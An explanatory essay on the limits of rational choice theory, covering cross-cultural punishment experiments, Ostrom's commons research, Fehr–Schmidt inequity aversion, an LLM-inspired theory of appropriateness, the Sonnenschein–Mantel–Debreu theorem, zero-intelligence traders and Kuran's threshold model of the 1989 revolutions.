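In an experiment published in 2002, the Swiss-based economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players punish one another after seeing what everyone had contributed. Each punishment point cost the punisher one token and took three from the person punished. If each of the other three players spends 2 tokens to punish Anna, she loses 18 of her 44 tokens and ends up with 26, less than the 32 she would have had by contributing.

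A selfish player wouldn't spend those 2 tokens. Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups after every round so nobody met the same person twice, and a punisher could not benefit if the person punished later contributed more. Players punished anyway, and most of the punishment was by people who had contributed more than average against people who had contributed less. Contributions rose when players could punish and fell when they couldn't. *Explaining Antisocial Punishment*, a later psychological paper, cites the experiment for the finding that anger motivates people to punish.

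This seemed to solve Olson's problem without a state, and many researchers took it to be true of people in general. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same game with 1,120 students of similar age and class in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and nobody learned who had punished them. The figures below are average contributions, out of 20 tokens, for six of the cities.

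| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Players in Melbourne cooperated least of all when they could not punish, but contributed well over twice as much as players in Athens when they could. In five of the 16 cities, punishment made no significant difference.

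Punishment of free riders differed only a little between cities. Cities differed much more in what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, in which players paid to punish people who had contributed as much as they had, or more. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in Muscat and Athens players punished contributors about as hard as free riders. People contributed less in cities where antisocial punishment was more common. Much of it looks like revenge, since players who had lost tokens in one round tended to punish contributors in the next, presumably guessing that the contributors were responsible.

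Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where surveys find more tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law is weaker. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that private punishment works best when it supplements good courts and police. That is plausible, but a comparison of 16 groups of students can't show whether bad courts make people vengeful or something else causes both.

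Even within one culture, it is hard to say when punishment works. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game and tried 360 combinations on 7,100 people. Most features mattered only in combination with others. For instance, punishment was more effective in longer games, but how much more depended on whether players could talk. Their statistical models still predicted the results of new experiments better than experts did. So the game has regularities that hold for new cases, but nobody could have derived them from the payoffs.

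### Pastures and fishing grounds

Laboratory games played with tokens are a poor substitute for situations in which a village depends on a shared forest. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying how people manage pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals that no individual owns. The standard argument implied that users would ruin such resources unless a government took control or divided them into private plots. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had managed shared resources for centuries without either, and others that had failed.

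The Swiss village of Törbel adopted a rule in 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the shared alpine pasture than he could feed through the winter. An official fined anyone who broke it and kept half the fine. At Alanya in Turkey, fishermen drew lots for the fishing sites and then moved by one site each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. A man whose turn it was had good reason to arrive early and chase off intruders, so the village needed no inspector.

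Rational choice theory can easily accommodate these cases, because the rules penalise cheating and reward people who catch cheats, the kinds of incentive Olson had in mind. It has more difficulty explaining why anyone makes the rules. Rules are a public good, because everyone benefits from them whether or not they helped to draw them up, so a selfish villager would also leave that work to others. Repeated dealings between neighbours can make cooperation an equilibrium, but they usually allow many other equilibria, including mutual neglect. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), a study of public goods games in Honduras, reports that groups in 134 villages split in this way, some settling at high cooperation and others at low.

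In her 1997 presidential address to the American Political Science Association, Ostrom proposed broadening rational choice theory rather than giving it up. The theory of the perfectly informed, selfish maximiser would remain as a special case that works well in competitive markets. Elsewhere, she argued, theorists should assume that people have limited information, learn norms and rules of thumb, and treat well those who treat them well. Whether groups cooperate then depends on trust, reputation and reciprocity, and on conditions that encourage these, such as small numbers and a chance to talk. The proposal fits her evidence much better than Olson's argument alone. But a villager may follow a norm he learned from his parents without weighing advantages and disadvantages, and it isn't obvious that a theory that includes such norms is still about people choosing what they most prefer.

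### Different tastes or different expectations?

Becker's assumption is easier to defend than the early results suggest, because people in different societies might have the same preferences but expect different things of one another. If most people like to cooperate as long as others do, a small difference in trust could produce a large difference in behaviour.

*The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies* supports this defence. In one-shot public goods games, people in Morocco and Turkey cooperated less than people in Britain and the United States. Differences in beliefs explained most of this gap, far more than differences in willingness to cooperate given what others do.

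The largest study so far, *Homo cooperans* (2026) by Peter Andre and three colleagues, paired 101,123 people in 125 countries with an anonymous compatriot and asked each whether to cooperate at some cost to themselves. About two thirds did. According to The Optimist Daily's *Today's Solutions* (2026), the figure was 69 per cent, but participants guessed that only 47 per cent of their compatriots would cooperate. If people cooperate more when they expect others to, correcting this underestimate might raise cooperation without changing anyone's preferences.

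The variation between countries may also be smaller than a few striking cases suggest. When researchers pooled 1,506 studies of cooperation between strangers in 70 societies and adjusted for differences in study design, they found very little variation between societies. Some effects of constraints also look much the same across countries. *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse, 2026) describes a game in which players could pay to protect only themselves or contribute to protecting everyone. In all 34 countries, players with more money were much more likely to pay for their own protection, and players with less money often ended up unprotected.

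But *Homo cooperans* also counts against a single set of preferences. People's decisions to cooperate depended on their beliefs about others, their views about what one ought to do, and their preferences, and the weight of each varied between countries in line with history and culture. The wish to match what others do isn't universal either. In rural Mozambique, Allen, Karachiwalla and Rakshit asked people how much they would give to a community programme, depending on how many others gave. About 30 per cent would give less as more people joined in. Earlier research had found almost no one of this type. Perhaps they thought the programme needed them less, which is a sensible reason, but a wish to match others would have led them to give more.

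Expectations alone do not explain how people play these games. A selfish player in a one-shot public goods game keeps her tokens whether she expects the others to give 0 or 60. Expectations matter only to someone who also wants to do her share or to avoid being exploited, so the theorist has to add something like fairness to the utility function.

### Envy and guilt in a formula

In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known way of doing this. For two people, a player's utility is

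U = *x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

Here *x* is what she gets and *y* is what the other player gets. The parameter α measures how much she minds being behind, and β how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α. They also assume that β is below 1, so nobody would burn money just to stop being richer than someone else. If α and β are both 0, she is selfish.

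Suppose a responder with an α of 0.5 gets an offer of £20 out of £100. Accepting would leave her £60 behind the proposer, so it is worth 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10. Refusing leaves both with nothing and is worth 0, so she refuses. Accepting £25 is worth 25 − 0.5 × 50 = 0, so she accepts any offer above £25. She maximises utility whether she refuses or accepts. A selfish proposer who knows her α will offer just over £25.

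This is a good reply to the claim that the ultimatum game refutes rational choice theory, because the game refutes only the thick version, in which people care about nothing but money. The formula can also be tested, because a researcher can estimate α in one game and use it to predict behaviour in another.

For that reason the formula can also fail. It predicts that a dictator will give either nothing or half. Each pound she gives costs her £1 and narrows the gap by £2, so if β is above 0.5 she will keep giving until the two are equal, and if it is below 0.5 she will give nothing. Yet the most common gift was 25 per cent among the Tsimane and 10 per cent among the Hadza. The formula also predicts that nobody will refuse a generous offer. Accepting £60 out of £100 is worth 60 − 20β, which is more than the 0 from refusing for any β below 3, but the Au and Gnau often refused such offers. Nor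 would a player with these preferences pay to punish someone who had contributed more and so earned less, unless she expected him to punish her or hoped to influence later rounds.

Theorists can revise the theory to fit each of these results. A nonlinear version of the formula allows for dictators who give a quarter. Theorists can also add a dislike of being in debt to explain the Au results, and a taste for revenge to explain those from Athens. These revisions may well be correct. The dislike of debt, at least, has independent support, because ethnographers had described gift-giving in New Guinea before anyone ran the games there. But the list of motives now comes from ethnography, and the theory of choice can accommodate any motive ethnographers find.

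Motives also change with the situation. The Orma noticed that the public goods game resembled their *harambee*, a collection for a school or road in which richer households are expected to give more. They called it the harambee game, and richer players contributed more. Wealth made no difference in the ultimatum game, which didn't remind them of a harambee. Students also contributed more to a group fund when experimenters presented it as a community event than as an investment, though the payoffs were identical. Behaviour is still partly consistent across games, since in the six societies that played both, those with higher ultimatum offers also tended to contribute more to the public good.

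Henrich and colleagues keep the theory's basic scheme, in which people act on preferences, beliefs and constraints, but drop the assumptions that preferences are selfish and that they come from outside society. They think people learn preferences from those around them and then hold them as goals in their own right. The scheme still makes some correct predictions, for example that people will contribute more when contributions bring the group a higher return. But it doesn't explain why the whale hunters offered 58 per cent and the Machiguenga 26, since both groups may have maximised utility. A defender of Becker could add that both groups want other people's respect but live under different rules about what earns it. That would preserve the assumption of stable preferences, but the rules would then explain the difference in offers.

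### What someone like me does

An explanation could also start from the rules people follow. Henrich and colleagues suggested in 2001 that players facing an unfamiliar game asked themselves "What familiar situation is this game like?" and then did whatever was appropriate in that situation. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Google DeepMind, turn a similar idea into a general theory of action. They propose that people act by asking what a person like them does in a situation like this one.

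Their model for how people answer is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a passage will continue. They suppose that the brain contains a comparable network that has absorbed the culture the person grew up in. In one of their examples, Alice chooses between an apple and a banana without a utility being assigned to either. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, the network completes the pattern, and she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the most likely continuation is that she eats the banana.

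In this account, a norm exists when a community habitually approves of some acts and disapproves of others. Disapproval works mainly by showing everyone who sees or hears of it what people do and don't do, and only partly by penalizing the offender. Norms become automatic after people have followed them many times, which would explain why people often can't say why an act is wrong.

Rational choice can be seen as one learned routine among others. People in communities that expect it, such as economists or managers, list their options, work out the consequences and choose the option with the highest expected value. Others follow different routines. Leibo and colleagues note that Hadza bow makers make excellent hunting bows without understanding some of the trade-offs in the design, and explain their choices by saying that this is the Hadza way.

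The claim that this theory should replace rational choice theory rests on parsimony, the principle that if two theories explain the same facts, the simpler is preferable. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour. They argue that pattern completion can explain everything rational choice theory does, since a person can learn to calculate, and other things besides. Rational choice theory needs a mechanism that maximises and, for each situation, a utility function that the theorist supplies, while their theory needs only pattern completion.

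The complaint about utility functions is fair, as the additions for the Au and for Athens show. But counting mechanisms is a misleading measure of simplicity, because the single mechanism here is a network with an enormous number of adjustable connections, which can learn almost any pattern. Its behavior depends on its training, its memories and the questions it works through, all of which the theorist has to supply. In the apple example, the memory that Alice likes apples functions as a preference. Leibo and colleagues would answer that she acquired this memory through experience, whereas economists take tastes as given. That is an advantage of their account, though Leibo and colleagues take the culture as given and say little about where it came from.

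Parsimony also counts in a theory's favour only if the theory rules something out. Thin rational choice theory at least rules out cycles, such as preferring a red dress to a blue one, blue to green and green to red. Pattern completion allows this cycle, because each pair of dresses may call up a different memory. It also allows consistent choices, because a person may have learned to be consistent. If pattern completion can reproduce everything rational choice theory explains, it can't rule out any of that behaviour.

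Leibo and colleagues' theory might still rule out some behaviour that rational choice theory allows and that nobody has yet observed. They hold that deeply ingrained norms change through repetition and not through argument, and they expect newcomers to adopt a community's norms by watching whom it censures. A rational chooser, however, could drop a habit as soon as she saw a good reason to. An experimenter could therefore give people a convincing reason to abandon a long-practised norm, keep everyone else's reactions the same, and see whether people drop it at once. If many did, that would count against their theory. But its defenders could reply that the norm was not ingrained, or that these people had learned to act on good arguments, unless they had settled both points before the experiment.

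A stricter test would use an actual language model. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a model trained on enough of a culture's writing can stand in for the people who share that culture. Researchers could train one on text from a society where nobody has played the ultimatum game, have it predict the offers and refusals, and then run the game there. The training text would have to exclude everything written about such experiments, since a model trained on Henrich's results could simply repeat them. If the predictions were accurate, the model would have predicted a society's sense of fairness without first measuring it, which no utility function has done. Leibo and colleagues report no such test, and there may not be enough writing from the Machiguenga or the Hadza to train a model on.

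## Market demand from rational and random buyers

The difficulties so far have been with individuals: how they weigh small chances, why they bother to vote, and what they think a stranger deserves. Rational choice theory also has a difficulty in the study of markets, where it is most established. In the 1970s three economists proved that even if every consumer has consistent preferences and always buys the best basket she can afford, the theory yields almost no laws about what a market does.

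### Tea growers and bakers

Their theorem concerns the simplest kind of economy, in which people trade goods they already own at the going prices. A person's excess demand for a good is the amount she wants minus the amount she has. The market's excess demand is the sum of everyone's, and it is positive in a shortage, negative in a glut and zero in equilibrium.

Suppose a group of growers owns 12 packets of tea and a group of bakers owns 12 cakes. The growers want two packets of tea with every cake, and the bakers want two cakes with every packet. A cake always costs £1. When tea costs £2 a packet, the growers' stock is worth £24. Two packets and a cake cost £5, so the growers can afford 4.8 such sets and want 9.6 packets. The bakers' stock is worth £12. Two cakes and a packet cost £4, so the bakers can afford 3 such sets and want 3 packets.

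| Price of tea | Growers want | Bakers want | Excess demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.50 | 6 | 4.8 | −1.2 |
| £1 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| £2 | 9.6 | 3 | +0.6 |

Everyone in this example is rational, yet their total demand for tea rises when its price rises. A higher price shifts income from the bakers, who mostly want cake, to the growers, who mostly want tea. The bakers buy less tea, but the growers can afford to keep more of their own, and their increase is larger than the bakers' reduction.

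The market is in equilibrium at £1, but it won't stay there. If the price drifts above £1, there is a shortage, and if sellers respond to shortages by charging more, the price rises further. Below £1, a glut pushes it further down. If people are at least slightly willing to swap one good for the other, there are at least two other equilibria, one where tea is cheap and one where it is expensive. Where the price ends up then depends on where it started, so knowing everyone's preferences isn't enough to predict it.

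### Three properties and nothing else

The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, named after Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu, shows that examples like this are not freaks. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains that three properties of a rational person's excess demand carry over to the market. It is continuous, so a tiny change in prices never makes it jump. It depends only on relative prices, because doubling every price also doubles the value of what people own. Finally, its total value is zero, because people spend exactly what their goods are worth. At a tea price of £2, for instance, the shortage of 0.6 packets is worth £1.20, and so is the matching glut of 1.2 cakes. If p is the list of prices and Z(p) the market's excess demand for each good, the last two properties are

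Z(λp) = Z(p) for any positive λ, and p · Z(p) = 0

Debreu proved in 1974 that the excess demand of a market of rational consumers need have only three properties: it varies continuously with prices, stays the same when all prices change in proportion, and has a total value of zero. For any function with these properties and any positive minimum price, some population of textbook consumers, who always want more and prefer mixtures to extremes, has exactly that excess demand at all prices above the minimum. A group may therefore fail the test for consistent purchases even though each of its members would pass it.

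Debreu's proof uses an odd mixture of people, each of whom always wants to buy more of one particular good, whatever the prices, but the result does not depend on that mixture. Kirman and a colleague showed in 1986 that it still holds if everyone has identical preferences and nearly the same income. Mantel had already shown that it holds if each person keeps dividing her spending between goods in the same proportions as she gets richer. The problem disappears if everyone has the same preferences and also keeps to the same proportions, because moving income from one person to another then leaves total demand unchanged. Few economists would consider it plausible that both conditions hold.

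*Critical Mathematical Economics and Progressive Computer Science* (2025) describes the theorem as the "endpoint" of the attempt to show that a market economy is stable and maximises welfare. This is fair if the attempt starts from rationality alone. But the theorem shows only that rational consumers don't guarantee a stable market. It doesn't show that real markets are unstable, and an attempt that adds facts about real incomes and tastes may still succeed.

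The theorem also leaves out prices close to zero. The economist Yves Balasko argued that far fewer shapes are possible when these are included. *Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number* (2025) reports that the theorem does not extend in the obvious way to all positive prices. Kirman thinks this hardly affects his point, and he seems right. A finite number of equilibria can still be large, and the tea market goes wrong at ordinary prices.

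### One person standing for millions

Macroeconomists often avoid the problem by treating all consumers as a single maximiser, the representative agent, whose choices match the population's total. A single textbook consumer's excess demand does have a unique and stable equilibrium, but treating the population as one consumer assumes away the step in Coleman's scheme from individuals back up to society. Kirman thinks economists should abandon the representative agent.

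His first objection is that, given the theorem, economists have no reason to expect a crowd of maximisers to behave like one maximiser. Even where the crowd does behave that way, a new policy may change this. Stricter rules on buying shares with borrowed money, for example, change the behaviour of only some investors. The representative agent whose choices matched the investors' total before the change will not match it afterwards, so her reaction is a poor guide to the policy's effects.

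A representative consumer's preferences can also be a misleading guide to what is good for people. In 1984 Michael Jerison constructed a numerical example with two consumers and a representative who makes the same purchases as the two of them combined. The representative prefers one situation to another, but both consumers prefer the second. An economist who used the representative's preferences to choose between policies would pick the one that both consumers like less.

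Kirman's last objection is that when a model with a representative agent fails a test, nobody knows whether the theory of individuals is wrong or only the assumption that there is one individual. American consumption, for instance, seemed to respond less to changes in income than a far-sighted saver's would. Some economists rescued the theory by giving the representative agent elaborate ways of interpreting her income. Richard Clarida instead built a model of ordinary savers who differ only in age, and their total consumption was as smooth as the real figures. In this case, adding up the consumption of separate individuals helped rational choice theory, because each of them behaved as the theory predicts.

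The usual defence of the representative agent is that it makes macroeconomics much simpler. Kirman compares this reasoning to looking for lost keys under a street light because it is easier to see there.

### What incomes reveal

Many economists concluded that rationality has no testable consequences for markets. Chiappori, Ekeland and colleagues (2002), in *Testable implications of general equilibrium theory*, quote Kenneth Arrow's view that "in the aggregate, the hypothesis of rational behavior has in general no implications", but think it is too pessimistic. The theorem behind this view concerns how excess demand varies with prices while people's possessions stay fixed. Nobody can observe this variation, because researchers normally see markets only in equilibrium, where excess demand is zero. They can, however, observe how equilibrium prices change when people's possessions or incomes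 change.

Brown and Matzkin (1996), in *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold*, showed that rational choice by consumers does limit what such data can look like. Suppose Anna and Ben are the only consumers in a market. On Monday there are 3 packets of tea at £1 and 10 cakes at £2. On Tuesday there are 10 packets at £2 and 3 cakes at £1. Anna has £12 each day and Ben has £11, and together they buy everything. Nobody records who bought what.

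Anna can't have bought more than 3 packets of tea on Monday, so she bought at least 4.5 cakes. Monday's basket would have cost her at most £10.50 on Tuesday, so she could have bought it again and had money left over. By the same reasoning, she could have afforded Tuesday's basket on Monday. Her choices are therefore inconsistent whatever she bought, and so are Ben's, which means that no two rational consumers with stable preferences could have produced these figures.

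If the incomes are unknown, the contradiction disappears. Anna might have had £20 on Monday and £3 on Tuesday, and Ben the reverse, in which case two consistent people could have bought everything at those prices. Chiappori and colleagues proved more generally that when researchers know only the totals, and there are at least as many people as goods, rationality places no restrictions on how prices respond locally to changes in those totals. If researchers know what each person owned, rationality places strong restrictions on prices, and they can usually work out people's preferences from them.

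Brown and Matzkin wrote down, as a list of inequalities, everything that must be true if consumers are rational. They then used a theorem from algebra to show that the unobservable quantities, such as utilities, can be eliminated. In *Three Lectures on the Walrasian Hypotheses for Exchange Economies*, Brown (1997) compares this to the school rule that *ax*² + *bx* + *c* = 0 has a real solution only if *b*² − 4*ac* is at least 0, a condition that does not contain *x*.

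This is a good answer to Arrow, but it doesn't restore what the theorem took away. Brown also reports a proof, with Chris Shannon, that in economies with a given distribution of income, no finite set of market data can refute the claim that an equilibrium is locally unique and stable. So an economist can find out that consumers are not rational, but if they pass the test, she still doesn't know whether the price will return to its earlier level after a shock.

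### Order from differences between people

Another reply relies on how income is distributed across the population. In 1983 Werner Hildenbrand proved that if each higher income band contains fewer people than the one below, the market obeys the law of demand, meaning that total purchases of a good fall when its price rises. Equilibrium is then also unique and stable. Individuals need not obey the law. A poor family may buy more potatoes when their price rises, because it can no longer afford meat.

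This can happen only where people buy fewer potatoes as they get richer. But someone with no income buys no potatoes, so purchases must rise with income before they can fall. If poorer income bands contain more people than richer ones, the people whose purchases rise with income outweigh the others in the market total.

Real income distributions don't have quite this shape, since the very poorest band is seldom the largest. Kirman accepts this objection but thinks Hildenbrand overcame it in 1989 with a more empirical argument. The proof also takes incomes as given, whereas in the tea market the price of tea determines how rich the growers are. Still, Hildenbrand's result shows that differences between people, usually assumed to be a nuisance, can make market demand more orderly than the demand of individual buyers.

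Jean-Michel Grandmont went further in 1991 with an example in which people's preferences are so spread out that the market has a unique and stable equilibrium. The result requires people only to stay within their budgets, not to maximise anything. Kirman calls this "highly destructive" for anyone who has insisted that orderly demand must come from maximising.

### Shoppers who choose at random

Becker had made a similar discovery in 1962, with much simpler mathematics. Imagine shoppers who each have £100 to spend on two goods and pick a point at random on the budget line, which contains every combination that uses up the money. If the first good costs £1, a shopper may buy any amount from 0 to 100, and the average is 50. If the price rises to £2, she can buy at most 50, and the average falls to 25. With income *I* and price *p*,

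average purchase = *I* / 2*p*

The demand curve slopes down although nobody prefers anything to anything else. A single shopper has a one in four chance of buying more at £2 than at £1, for example 30 units rather than 10. But among 1,000 shoppers, the average will rarely be more than two or three units away from 50 at £1 and 25 at £2. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, quotes Becker's conclusion that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational".

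On average, random shoppers buy what a textbook consumer would buy if she always spent half her income on each good. Their combined demand therefore matches that of a single representative consumer, which is usually not true of rational shoppers. If the growers and bakers spent their money at random, they would want about 18 packets of tea at 50p, 12 at £1 and 9 at £2. The equilibrium at £1, which was unstable when everyone was rational, is now stable. So individual rationality is not sufficient for an orderly market, nor is it necessary for downward-sloping demand, which here results from the budget constraint.

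In *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior*, Becker lists the fall in demand when prices rise among the theorems of his approach, but acknowledges in a footnote that it doesn't require maximising. This concession matters because economists apply the theorem outside the market more often than any other, to subjects such as crime and family size.

Economists often argue that consumers behave as if they maximised utility, however they actually make decisions. Moscati and Tubaro (2011), in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, judge this defence weak because Becker's model shows that downward-sloping market demand also fits consumers who choose at random. Moscati and Tubaro survey six experiments that use random choice as a rival hypothesis, which is a fairer test because rational choice theory then has to predict behaviour better than random choice does.

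Random choice is a poor theory in other ways. It predicts that a 10 per cent price rise will reduce purchases of salt and holidays alike by about 9 per cent, although people cut back on some goods much more readily than on others. Some smokers respond to an announced tax before they have to pay it, which random shoppers would not do. An article on Econlib, an economics website, also points out that Becker's argument works only when a constraint directly changes people's options. A close election, for example, doesn't change what a voter can do, so random choice gives no reason to expect higher turnout. Becker needed the assumption that people maximise more as he extended his approach beyond shops and budgets.

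### Traders with no strategy

Israel Kirzner replied to Becker in 1962 that if everyone accepts the going price, nobody sets it, so at least some people must act with a purpose. Gode and Sunder ran a kind of test of this claim in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993) by having computer programs set prices at random.

Gode and Sunder used a double auction, in which buyers call out bids and sellers call out offers until a bid and an offer meet. Each buyer has a private value for a unit of the good, and each seller has a private cost. The programs called out random whole numbers from 1 to 200. Unconstrained programs could call any of these numbers, while constrained programs could not bid above their value or offer below their cost. Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the traders' total gains divided by the largest gains possible. *Zero intelligence in economics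 and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that efficiency was close to 99 per cent for both business students and constrained programs, and about 90 per cent for unconstrained programs.

An example from Tubaro helps explain the result. Five buyers value a unit at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The total gain is largest, at 24 − 9 = 15, when the first three buyers trade with the first three sellers. If all ten trade, the gain is only 30 − 25 = 5, whoever trades with whom.

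A constrained program with a value of 10 for the good bids about 5 on average, and one with a value of 2 bids about 1. The auction gives priority to the highest bid and the lowest offer, so buyers with high values and sellers with low costs usually trade first. The remaining buyers then have values of 4 and 2, and the remaining sellers have costs of 7 and 9. Any trade between them would involve a loss, which the constraint prevents.

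Gode and Sunder called the constraint against trading at a loss a budget limit imposed by the market, and concluded that the market's rules matter far more than the traders' motives or intelligence. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue instead that the programs are refusing trades that would leave them worse off, which is part of what people mean by rationality. A buyer who values a good at £10 may have £50 in her pocket, and a market could stop her from bidding £30 only if its organisers found out how much she valued the good and took away her spare cash. Tubaro agrees that refusing such trades takes some intelligence, but she distinguishes it from maximising, since the programs accept any gain, however small.

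Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices converge in these markets. Within a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with the constrained programs and 1.70 with human traders. It was 1.74 with programs that use past bids and offers to estimate which prices others will accept, and then choose the most profitable. These programs learn and pursue profit, but they fall far short of full strategic rationality.

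*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the efficiency result and finds that it depends crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the trading rules. This supports the claim that rules matter, but it also means the result may not hold for other markets. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) now holds that some market outcomes are robust to differences in traders' intelligence and others are sensitive to them. In the double auction, getting goods to the people who value them most requires little more than suitable rules and traders who refuse to trade at a loss, while a steady price also requires traders who learn.

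## The revolutions of 1989

Traders in an auction can learn from each other's bids and offers, but people under a dictatorship learn much less about each other's views, because those who dislike the government usually keep quiet about it. The economist Kuran based a rational choice theory of revolution on this silence in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). The paper appeared in April, and by the end of the year communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe.

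The Nation's *History Didn’t Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* describes how the revolt spread. Marches in Hungary that spring helped push a reforming government into negotiations. In the summer, Solidarity, the Polish opposition party, won an election decisively. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, students in Prague began protesting about a week later, and one-party rule in Czechoslovakia was over by the end of the month.

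East Germany had seen no mass demonstrations since 1953, when the regime violently put down a revolt by half a million people. About 1,200 people gathered at a church in Leipzig on 4 September 1989, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) reports that people in the city demonstrated on thirteen Mondays in a row from 25 September, and that more than 300,000 came on 6 November. East Germany ceased to exist about a year after the first of those demonstrations.

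Hardly anyone had expected the revolutions of 1989. When the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked East Germans in early 1990 whether they had expected such a revolution a year earlier, 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise. Kuran had already found that earlier revolutions were just as unexpected. Lenin told an audience in early 1917 that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's great explosion, and the tsar fell within weeks. The CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure sixteen months before he fled. Even in December 1978, a month before the Shah fled, Ayatollah Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take their leader when his French visa ran out.

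### Reasons to march

Olson's free-rider problem is especially acute in a revolution. Nobody would notice one marcher missing from a crowd of 100,000, and unlike a voter, a marcher risks being beaten or imprisoned.

Kuran accepts that one person can't change the outcome, and his theory leaves out the hope of changing it as a motive. In his theory, people choose which side to support in public based on how each choice would affect them personally. They benefit from the company and favour of the side they support, and these benefits grow with the size of that side. Pretending to hold a view they don't, which Kuran calls preference falsification, makes them suffer. He therefore distinguishes a person's private preference, which she would reveal in a secret ballot, from her public one.

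Let *x* be her private view, from 0 for someone wholly on the government's side to 1 for someone wholly against it, and let S be the share of people she expects to side with the opposition. She joins the opposition if

F(S) + N(*x*) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − *x*)

F is her reward for siding with the opposition, and f is her reward for siding with the government. N is the value she puts on being honest, which is greater the closer her public position is to her private view.

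Suppose each side's rewards are worth 10 times its share of the population, and honesty is worth 8 times the closeness of the two views. The condition then reduces to S > 0.9 − 0.8*x*. Someone wholly against the government joins once more than 10 per cent of people have. Someone with no preference joins once more than 50 per cent have, and a wholehearted supporter once more than 90 per cent have. Each person thus has a threshold, the share of others who must protest before she does.

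Now suppose the government loosens its control, so that siding with it is worth only 7 times its share. Its fiercest opponents will march even if they expect to march alone, and the person with no preference needs only 41 per cent. This fits the French historian Alexis de Tocqueville's observation that a bad government is in most danger when it begins to reform. The Shah had given the press more freedom and allowed open trials shortly before the protests grew.

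The value of honesty also explains why people don't all change sides at once. In an earlier theory by Gordon Tullock, people respond only to rewards and punishments, so everyone who faces the same ones should switch at the same time. Some of the Shah's supporters stayed loyal at great risk even after he had gone. In Kuran's theory, these are the people who privately liked him most.

### One person in ten

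Kuran's best-known illustration has ten people. The first row of the table gives their thresholds, as percentages of the group.

| Thresholds | Protest stops at |
|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 90% |
| 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 20% |

In the first group, one person will protest regardless of what the others do. That person makes up 10 per cent of the group, but the next two people will join only if 20 per cent are already protesting, so they stay at home and the protest does not grow.

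In the second group, one of those two people has a threshold of 10 instead of 20, perhaps because a policeman insulted her. She joins the lone protester, which makes 20 per cent and brings in the third person. That makes 30 per cent and brings in the fourth, and so on until nine people are protesting. Only the person who needs 100 per cent stays at home, because she can never see everyone protesting before she joins. The average threshold has fallen only from 47 to 46.

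The third group has the same average as the first. The insulted woman still joins, but the next person now needs 30 per cent, so the protest stops at two people. A pollster who knew only the average level of discontent could not tell these groups apart. The idea of thresholds comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter and from Schelling. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) illustrates the lesson with Kuran's image of two identical sparks, one of which sputters while the other starts a prairie fire.

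A rumour could also have started the revolt in the first group. If everyone believed that 20 per cent were already protesting, three people would turn out, and the same sequence would follow. Leaders can therefore matter without changing anyone's opinion. Khomeini, for example, worked hard to convince people that the Shah's soldiers secretly sympathised with the crowds.

In the theory, hunger and injustice change people's private preferences, but they can't set off a revolt unless somebody has a threshold low enough to start it. This helps explain why theories that trace revolutions directly to frustration have done badly. Kuran cites a study of France between 1830 and 1960 that found no correlation between collective violence and the extent of discontent.

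### Surprise as a prediction

Foreseeing a revolution requires knowing people's thresholds, which people under a dictatorship have good reason to hide. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied his theory to Eastern Europe and predicted that revolutions would inevitably continue to surprise the world. Two years earlier he had been more hopeful. He thought pollsters might soon be able to track hidden discontent, though he warned that announcing a high risk of revolution could itself start one or prompt the government to prevent it.

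A method that repeatedly and correctly predicted the country and year of revolutions would refute Kuran's prediction that they will come as a surprise. But failing to foresee revolutions does little to confirm his explanation, since they would be equally surprising if they resulted from chance or from quarrels inside the ruling party. Confirming the theory requires more specific evidence.

If many people joined the winning side of a revolution without believing in it, the new rulers should distrust their own supporters. Revolutionary governments in France, Russia and Iran did persecute people who had helped bring them to power, and theories based on frustration give no reason to expect this. The persecutions support Kuran's theory only moderately, because rulers also purge allies to get rid of rivals.

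Direct evidence of preference falsification is harder to get. Four years before the Shah fell, most politically important Iranians rushed to join his new party, and many later said they had resented having to join. Kuran admits that people who have served a fallen regime have a strong motive to say this. Their testimony would be much more convincing if someone had recorded it before the revolution.

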